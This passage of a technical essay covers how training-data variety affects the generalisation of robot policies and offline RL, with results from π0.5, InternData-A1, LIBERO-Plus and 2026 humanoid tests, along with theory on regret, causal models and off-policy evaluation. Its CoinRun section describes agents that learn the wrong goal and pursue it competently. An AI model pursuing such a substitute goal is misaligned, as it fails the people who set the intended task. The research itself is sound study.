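Experiments with such policies show how the variety of a fixed dataset affects a cloned policy, but not whether a method that also learned from rewards would do better with the same recordings. In Procgen, more levels helped all six offline methods, so the benefit of variety is probably not limited to cloning. Some robot training uses outcomes indirectly. For the last stage of π0.5's training, Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes below a certain length, which works as a crude reward for success and speed. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence,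 the company that develops the π models, added RL in π*0.6 to improve success rates and throughput on real tasks.

### Places, objects and demonstrations

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran a real-robot counterpart of the Procgen sweeps. People recorded demonstrations with portable hand-held grippers, and a robot arm then had to do the same task somewhere new. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the group used 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and a different object in each of 32 places, recording 120 demonstrations every time.

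They then trained policies on subsets of these recordings, varying the number of places or objects separately from the number of demonstrations in each. Every subset came from the same pool of human demonstrations, so, unlike in Procgen, the experts did not change with the number of places. Testers gave each stage of an attempt up to three points, and a normalised score of 1 means full marks.

The policies handled new objects in a familiar place more easily than they handled new places. With eight training objects, they scored above 0.8 on unseen objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Scores in new places rose more slowly as the number of training places grew, but they rose even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

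Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of place and object, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. So a company with many workshops would do better to record a short session in each than a long one in a few, at least for tasks of this difficulty.

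The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = β · Xᵅ

where X is the number of training pairs and α is negative. From the fitted curve, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. With 32 pairs the policy scored 0.93, so each doubling would have to remove about 30% of the remaining shortfall. The formula assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero. Six data points were too few to estimate a floor, so the real curve may flatten sooner.

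As a practical check, four people spent one afternoon recording two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each pair. In eight new places with new objects, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding and 90% at unplugging, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. These rates varied between places, with a standard deviation of 10 to 19 percentage points across the eight.

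Besides the 32 places, the policy benefited from the varied pictures used to train DINOv2, its vision network. When Lin and colleagues instead trained a network of the same size from scratch, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03. With the smallest version of DINOv2, the score was 0.66. They also found that prediction error on held-out demonstrations often did not track performance on the robot, as other groups had found with cloned policies in simulation.

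### A hundred training homes

Robot demonstrations seldom test this kind of generalisation. Physical Intelligence observes that even impressive ones usually take place in a specific environment, often with training data from the same or a very similar scene. Black and colleagues tried to avoid this with π0.5, a model that controls two-armed robots on wheels. They recorded these robots for about 400 hours in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned images from the web.

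One experiment measured the effect of variety by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version used the same number of distinct samples, so only the number of locations changed. The versions were tested in mock homes absent from their training data, where the tasks were putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

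Black and colleagues also trained a control model on data from the test homes, and it performed about as well as the model trained on data from 104 other locations. This comparison is more informative than an ordinary generalisation gap because both models did the same chores in the same rooms, and only one had been trained on data from those rooms.

Both results depended on the other data sources, without which even a model trained in the test homes performed significantly worse. Each source seemed to help with particular kinds of novelty, as in Tobin and colleagues' work with synthetic images. Leaving out the data from either the fixed arms in other homes or the laboratory robots significantly reduced performance on the chores. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it reduced performance when the robot had to pick up kinds of object absent from the robot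 data.

The final test used three real homes, with ten attempts at each chore. The robots made consistent progress, with results similar to those in the mock homes. The rooms, furniture and individual objects were new to the model, but the types of robot and the chores were familiar.

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* reported that this successor could use new kitchen appliances and make a robot fold laundry, although the training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry. The company calls these results the first signs of compositional generalisation. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the laundry result is combinatorial interpolation, because only the pairing of task and robot was new.

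### Demonstrations from randomised simulators

Most research groups lack the resources to record data in a hundred homes. For *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead generated 630,000 demonstrations, or 7,433 hours, in a simulator with 227 rooms, four types of robot and 70 tasks. Engineers wrote scripts for skills such as picking and pushing, a motion planner turned them into joint movements, and the program kept only successful attempts. No policy learned by trial and error. Eight consumer graphics cards can produce about 210 hours of data a day, so they would need about five weeks to produce the whole set.

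The program randomises several things between episodes:

- It moves the cameras by up to 5 cm and turns them by up to 5°.
- It draws the lighting from 174 settings, with random colour temperature and brightness.
- It replaces target objects with others of the same category, and changes their positions and the layout of the table and background.
- It picks one of the 40 most promising grasps, and varies where the robot touches doors, lids and clothes.

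This list omits friction, weight and motor delays, although holding some of these constant during training sharply reduced success for Peng's puck-pushing arm. Tian and colleagues suggest that many manipulation tasks tolerate small control errors, which is more plausible for a gripped object than for one that slides freely.

The researchers trained a model with the π0 design on this dataset alone and compared it with the official π0, which had learned from Physical Intelligence's large private collection of real recordings. Both models were then trained further on demonstrations of the test tasks, so the comparison measures the value of the simulated data as a starting point, not zero-shot performance. On 49 simulated tasks, the new model succeeded in 60.0% of attempts and the official one in 55.0%. In cluttered versions of the same scenes, the rates were 26.5% and 20.0%. A model with no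 robot pretraining succeeded in 23.5% of attempts in the original scenes and 2.5% in the cluttered ones.

The further training used only tidy scenes, so the cluttered versions tested environment shift. Randomised pretraining reduced the effect of this shift, but the model still lost more than half of its success rate. On five real tasks it outperformed the official π0 by 6.2%, and on four harder ones the two were about equal.

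Tian and colleagues also compared their data with three public datasets:

| Pretraining data | Type | Simulated tasks, tidy | Simulated tasks, cluttered | Sorting rubbish, real robot | Passing a bottle, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| AgiBot World | Real | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| RoboCasa | Simulated | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
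| Open X-Embodiment | Real | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |

RoboCasa nearly matched AgiBot World in simulation but did far worse on real robots, so a simulated score can be a poor guide to a dataset's value. Tian and colleagues attribute their own result to realistic rendering and the amount of data. If the real tasks had 30 attempts each, as in their other real tests, their lead over AgiBot World on the bottle-passing task is one success.

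The mix of skills in the dataset mattered as well as the volume. Pick-and-place tasks make up 31% of the dataset, and leaving them out lowered success in cluttered scenes by 2.5 points. Tasks with hinged or sliding parts, such as microwaves and drawers, make up only 12%, but leaving them out lowered success by 5.5 points. Tian and colleagues suspect that the variety of movements explains the difference, though they have not tested this separately.

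One study tested how many simulated demonstrations it takes to replace a real one by further training a pretrained model on either simulated or real episodes of four tasks. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated episodes worked about as well as 200 real ones. For turning over packages and picking out objects named in an instruction, it took about 1,600 simulated episodes to match 200 real ones. Each simulated episode cost less than a third of a cent, so even at eight to one, replacing a real episode cost less than three cents.

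On six other tasks, policies trained on 500 simulated episodes of each task and no real ones had success rates from 50% (making a sandwich) to 87% (closing a microwave) on real robots. Although the backgrounds, lighting and textures did not have to match the simulator, the camera views and the robot's joint commands had to match closely, so the engineers needed to know some features of the real setup in advance. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) reports similar zero-shot transfer with more than 10,000 hours of simulated data on 200 tasks. Its claim that such data can replace real recordings is likewise limited to controlled conditions.

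### Small changes to familiar tasks

Camera position is also a common weak point in tests that change one thing at a time. The best policies now succeed in more than 98% of attempts at LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such scores survive small changes to these tasks. Its 10,030 altered versions cover seven factors: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026) sets out the official zero-shot protocol, in which a policy trains only on the original demonstrations and then attempts each altered version once.

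The table gives success rates for three example policies: ΔWAM (*ΔWAM*, 2026), MCF-Proto (*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, 2026) and w²VLA (*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The policies differ in design and pretraining, so differences within a column are more informative than those within a row.

| What changes | ΔWAM | MCF-Proto | w²VLA |
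|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 60.9% | 69.7% | 9.8% |
| Object layout | 58.4% | 82.1% | 67.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91.2% | 80.1% | 88.6% |
| Lighting | 86.8% | 98.3% | 87.0% |

On the original tasks, ΔWAM succeeded in 98.2% of attempts and w²VLA in 88.6%. Compared with that baseline, rewording the instruction did not lower w²VLA's success rate, but moving the camera lowered it by almost 79 percentage points. Rewording did no harm because a separate planner interprets the instruction, so the exact wording never reaches the network that chooses the movements. However, that network uses the image to determine where to move the arm, and a new viewpoint changes how positions in the image correspond to positions on the table.

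MCF-Proto deals with this by describing movements relative to a local frame of reference derived from the observation, instead of fixed directions in the room. It did best of the methods in its comparison on the camera test, but still failed in about three of ten attempts. When the robot started in a different pose, its success rate was lower, at 66.0%, compared with 96.2% for ΔWAM.

An overall score can hide such faults. Camera changes account for 1,599 of the 10,030 versions, so a policy that failed all of them and passed everything else would still score 84%. In one failure that Fei and colleagues report, the camera had moved and a model misjudged the position of the object it had to pick up. In another, a new instruction described the target as a dark-coloured dish, and a model reached for the cookies.

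The tasks, objects and simulator in these tests are mostly familiar, and the changes are much smaller than a move to another home. The large losses do not contradict the results from real homes, because the training data differ. The stress tests are best read as a measure of what policies fail to learn from narrow demonstrations. The original LIBERO demonstrations give a policy little training in handling a new viewpoint, while data from 104 homes vary in many ways at once. In Xing and colleagues' camera experiment, repairing the policy required demonstrations that broke the link between view and task.

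### Factories and humanoids in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of its gains over an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

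The model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes a humanoid robot picking metal brackets out of bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, so this could mean 24 out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000.

The factory was only partly new to the model. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, told reporters that performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and had fallen only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. The small drop is encouraging evidence of transfer between two settings for the same job, but it doesn't show that the robot could start work in a new factory, or on a new task, without preparation.

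Other companies also prepare their robots on site. BMW Group scheduled another test deployment at its Leipzig plant from April 2026, before a summer pilot in which humanoids help assemble high-voltage batteries. A company that works with Physical Intelligence uses robots to fold customers' clothes in laundromats and homes, where garments vary in size and fabric. That company uses interventions by its own remote specialists as one measure of progress, so people still step in when the policy fails.

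General-purpose language models now compete with these specialised policies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene, and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

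OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano, an abacus or a conveyor belt. But in 90 episodes, all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Each test scene was new, but the models had practised the task in other scenes from the same simulator, so the test is closer to meta-RL than to zero-shot generalisation. The models also wrote their own control code after watching earlier attempts, so the test does not evaluate a policy fixed by offline training. Performance also depends on how a model connects to the robot. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

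Tests on real robots show fast progress from a low level. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, which ran 16 tasks 30 times each on a two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real robots, includes eight tasks that combine unfamiliar instructions with skills seen in training under other circumstances. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, puts two language models at the top of its overall index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. But on the hardest of RoboDojo's real-robot tasks, the best language model fully completes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and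 costs about $115 in computing.

Playground suggests that the recent gains come from developers training their language models specifically for robot use. Its evidence is that the leading models control robots much better than their coding skill would predict, but it notes that public results cannot confirm this. If the explanation is right, judging how new a test scene is to one of these models would require knowing what robot data its developer used.

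## What varied training data cannot supply

Adding training environments helps a policy generalise only across features that differ between them. If the marked spot is in the far right corner of the bench in all of a thousand workshops, the policy can learn the shortcut of aiming for the corner, because this fits the data as well as aiming for the spot does.

### The coin at the end of the level

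Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin at random in the test levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

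The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills and only the goal was wrong. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The probability p_agt(τ) averages over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) averages over fixed rules with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but, on average,

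p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The calculation is impractical in large environments, so they checked it in a small grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the first fitted far better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of the levels. Randomising the coin in just 2% of levels, about 2,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels already varied widely in layout, but that did not make up for the lack of variety in the coin's position.

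Counting collected coins can hide the fault, because an agent that simply runs to the right will hit some by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with the paper's own method learned to seek the coin, but it continued training on the test levels, without their rewards, so the result was not zero-shot.

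Training need not place the goal in every possible position. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco's group placed cheese within a region in the upper right corner, the agent performed better on fully random positions as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

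When the training data are consistent with more than one goal, the network and the training algorithm determine which one the agent learns. In another maze, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

### Why the problem carries over to recorded data

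These agents trained online and could try any action in any level, but no action could separate the coin from the end of the level, because the two were always together and touching the coin ended the episode. A log from the same levels contains only part of what an online agent could have observed there, so two reward functions that agree on every transition the levels allow also agree on every log. Pessimism does not help, because running right appears throughout the data and so incurs no penalty.

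The value function, on which offline RL depends, had the same fault. Langosco and colleagues measured its output on 950 images from different parts of the levels and found much higher values near the end, with no discernible effect from the coin. The policy had learned something slightly different from the value function. Values were highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. Correcting the values alone might therefore not correct the policy.

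### Rare exceptions and regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a policy may learn a substitute for the intended goal even if the two goals conflict in a few training levels. Suppose they conflict in a share α of the levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, its average return can be 0.99 out of a possible 1, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best return may well produce it. The same policy could earn nothing in a test where the goals always conflict.

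In the experiments, a simulated mouse moved through mazes. Domain randomisation failed in two of the three tasks until conflicting levels made up about 10% of training. In the third, where a dish usually marked the position of the cheese, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's own. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will select those more often. They prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, it is within ε of optimal for any mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so it could in principle act optimally in each one, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case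 regret zero.

All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1% of the levels were conflicting. The most advanced version, which also edited existing levels and used the exact best return for each, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of conflicting levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When it instead estimated the best return from earlier attempts, it did worse than domain randomisation in a task with keys and chests.

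With a fixed log, engineers could give more weight to recorded episodes with high regret, but they could not add a conflict that nobody recorded. They would also need correct rewards for the rare cases, where a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong.

### When no single policy suits every environment

The guarantee for low regret fails if the policy cannot see which environment it is in. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove this with a one-step example. Suppose M workshops look identical and each has M chutes, but workshop i accepts parts only through chute i. If workshop i occurs with probability p_i and the policy chooses chute i with probability q_i, the average return is

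p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_M q_M ≤ the largest p_i

A policy given the workshop's identity would earn 1, so any policy without that information falls short by at least 1 minus the largest p_i. With M equally likely workshops, the minimum shortfall is (M − 1)/M, which is 0.9 for ten workshops even with unlimited data from all of them.

The result depends on the standard of comparison. Wang and colleagues compare PERM with the best single policy, and in the same example every policy meets that standard because they all earn 0.1 on average. Ye and colleagues show that this weaker standard is achievable in general. The number of training environments their algorithm needs grows at the same rate as in PERM's bound, but the algorithm interacts with those environments instead of learning from a log.

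The other way out is to allow several attempts in the new workshop. Trying the ten chutes in random order costs 4.5 failures on average, after which the policy can use the right one every time. Over 100 attempts it loses 4.5 points, compared with 90 for a policy that never adapts. Ye and colleagues' method works similarly. It stores a small set of policies that together suit most of the likely environments, runs the one with the highest expected return, and discards it if the actual returns fall short. Its total loss over K episodes grows roughly as

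√(C · K)

where C is the smallest number of environments that together have a probability of at least 1 − 1/√K. Training on varied environments helps by making the list of candidates short.

This benefit shrinks as the agent makes more attempts. Ye and colleagues prove that for some families of environments, even knowing exactly how likely each one is can reduce the total loss by at most a factor of 16 in the long run, because the agent could have learned the same things from its own attempts. Where large losses are unacceptable, they recommend finding a training environment close to the target rather than training on a diverse set. That supports recording even a few minutes of data on the oiled bench.

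### Similar environments can still be hard

A single policy may suit every environment in a family and still be hard to find. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an algorithm needs, where each query reveals the reward and next state for one chosen state and action. The algorithm can sample any number of environments without adding to its query count.

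It starts from a standard result on how much small differences matter. If rewards differ by at most ξ_r per step and next-state probabilities by at most ξ_T, a policy's return differs between two environments by at most

H · (ξ_r + ξ_T)

With 100 steps, identical dynamics and reward differences of 0.001, the limit is 0.1, so a good policy for one environment will do almost as well in the others. With reward differences of 0.01, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of possible returns in that setting.

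At that second level, similarity is no longer enough. Malik and colleagues construct a family with the same deterministic dynamics throughout, reward differences of the order of 1/H, and a shared policy that is optimal from the starting state in every environment. Each environment is also easy to solve by itself. Yet finding a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best linear policy's can take a number of queries of the order of

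the smaller of Aᴴ and 2ᵈ

where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, that is about a billion. The states form a tree with Aᴴ paths. An algorithm can quickly find a path that works in one environment, but this tells it nothing about which path works in all of them.

An offline learner cannot choose its queries, because whoever recorded the log already chose them. In such a family of environments, a log of ordinary size will probably not contain the shared path unless the people who recorded it already knew the path.

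A stronger form of similarity removes the difficulty. If the shared policy is close to optimal from every state, and not only from the start, Malik and colleagues' algorithm can build a solution one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in a sample of environments, estimates the best return still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. The number of environments it samples for each step is

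(H²/ε²) · log(2HA/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 67,000 environments per step. The number grows moderately with the length of the task, but it is still far more than any company could record. The result also assumes shared, deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover a bench with different friction.

### What a robust policy must have learned

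Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This holds for any architecture or training method. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, so it predicts the effect of deliberately changing one of them.

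A small example shows how behaviour can reveal such a model. Suppose damp air makes a bench slippery with probability q, and dry air never does. A hard push earns 1 on a normal bench and −1 on a slippery one, while leaving the part alone earns 0. The agent cannot detect whether the bench is slippery or the air is damp, but it knows the share m of damp days, which the company can change with a humidifier. A hard push earns 1 − 2mq on average, so the best agent stops pushing hard once m exceeds 1/(2q). If it stops at m = 0.625, then q must be 0.8. An agent that acted on a different q would switch at a different point and choose wrongly for some values of m.

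The choices of an agent that is only nearly optimal reveal q less exactly, so they imply only an approximate model. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 on average, it could switch anywhere between m = 0.56 and m = 0.69, which puts q between about 0.73 and 0.89.

This works only if the best action changes somewhere, the shifts cover the point where it changes, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. If q were 0.4, a hard push would be right at every humidity, and an agent could perform perfectly without knowing q. *General agents contain world models* (2025) identifies another exception. An optimal agent that maximises only its immediate reward need not learn how its actions change the state.

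The example also suggests that engineers should vary the suspected causes independently of one another, and far enough to change the best action. Suppose oil makes the bench slippery in summer, when the air also happens to be damp. Damp air and slipping will then be correlated in a log from ordinary operation. Running a humidifier in winter would break that correlation, but more summers of data would not. The theorem implies that a policy without the right model will fail under some of the shifts, but it does not guarantee that a network trained on data varied this way will learn that model.

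### Why a log cannot test a policy for new dynamics

Before running a new policy, a team would like to estimate its return from the log. *Off-policy evaluation* does this for a policy that did not produce the data. One standard method, importance sampling, gives each recorded episode a weight according to how much more likely the new policy π is to choose its actions than the behaviour policy b:

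w = [π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] · …

The estimate is the average of each episode's return multiplied by its weight, w. Suppose operators made 800 hard pushes and 200 gentle ones, and 60 of the gentle ones succeeded. For a policy that always pushes gently, each gentle push has a weight of 5 and each hard one a weight of 0. The estimated success rate is 5 × 60/1,000 = 30%, which is the success rate of gentle pushes in the log.

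Long episodes make this unreliable even on the original bench. If a task takes ten pushes, only about one episode in ten million will consist entirely of gentle pushes, and its weight will also be about ten million. Other methods avoid such weights by fitting a value function or a dynamics model to the log, but the fitted function or model may contain errors.

A change of environment breaks the method in a different way. The weights contain no transition probabilities because those are the same for both policies on the same bench and cancel out. On the oiled bench they do not cancel, and each step needs the additional factor

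T_new(s′|s, a) / T_old(s′|s, a)

At best, the original log can be used to estimate T_old. If gentle pushes succeed 90% of the time on oiled steel, the estimate will still be 30%, and more data from the first workshop will only make that estimate more precise. Value functions and dynamics models fitted to the log have the same limitation. Two new workshops with opposite physics are equally compatible with a log that includes neither, so any calculation from that log gives the same answer for both.

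Some recordings from the target environment would provide evidence about T_new, and DARA's classifiers use such recordings to estimate the same ratio. A company with logs from many workshops could also train a policy on logs from 150 of them and evaluate it on logs from 50 others. This would estimate how well the policy performs in more workshops of the same kind, but not on a new kind of bench.

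### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

If a team cannot predict how a policy will perform, it may still be able to detect that conditions are unfamiliar. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use disagreement between several value functions as the warning sign. Their method, UARL, needs a simulator and a small log from the target environment, which it uses for checking and not for training:

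1. Record a dataset D in the basic simulator and a second dataset D′ with one parameter, such as mass, varied over a wider range.
2. Train a policy and several value functions that fit D but not D′.
3. Calculate how much the value functions disagree on the target log.
4. If they disagree by less than a threshold, run the policy on the real system.
5. Otherwise, add D′ to the familiar data, widen the range again, record a new D′, train further and return to step 3.

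Each value function Q_i has the loss

E_D[(Q_i − y_i)²] + λ · E_D′[exp(−(Q_i − y_i)²/(2δ²))]

where y_i is the target of the Bellman backup. The first term is the usual one. The second penalises Q_i for satisfying the Bellman equation on the unfamiliar data. With δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, the penalty falls from 1 to about 0.01 once Q_i is 0.03 away from its target. It pushes each value function away from its own target, not away from the others, so it does not guarantee disagreement. They could all move in the same direction.

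In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues widened the range of body mass in stages, up to ten times the normal value. UARL, combined with the offline RL method AWAC, separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at every stage. Two other methods did so only at some stages, and two more largely failed. Disagreement on the target log also fell as the return in the target environment rose. But that comparison covers only three stages of training for each of two algorithms, and further training could have improved both measures even if one is a poor predictor of the other.

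The researchers then tested the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs of a safe existing policy as the target log. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body walked stably in simulation, but the check blocked it because its value functions gave estimates that differed too much on the real recordings. After further training with a range of 3 kg either way, the policy passed. The researchers widened the friction range in the same way. The robot then completed every one-minute trial on concrete, carpet and a smooth coated floor, and carried a 3 kg load. The final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of 5 kg either way, so the check also limited unnecessary randomisation. Showing that the check was right to block the first policy would require running that policy on the robot too.

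Low disagreement does not prove safety because, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, value functions can agree by coincidence in conditions they have never seen, or share the same bias. For example, an ensemble trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end might agree perfectly that the end is valuable. The target log also came from the safe policy, so the new policy may reach states that the check did not cover. Danesh and colleagues argue that any change in dynamics must change the true values, but their proof treats an upper bound as a lower bound, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

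A similar check can run during operation and switch to a safer fallback when disagreement rises. An arm at a bench can stop, but a walking robot needs another policy that can keep it upright. An agent can also ask a human expert, though this takes the expert's time. The threshold for disagreement determines how often the check interrupts a run. If the check flags 90% of unfamiliar runs and 5% of familiar ones, and one run in a hundred is unfamiliar, 1,000 runs would produce about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones. A higher threshold would reduce interruptions but miss more unfamiliar runs.
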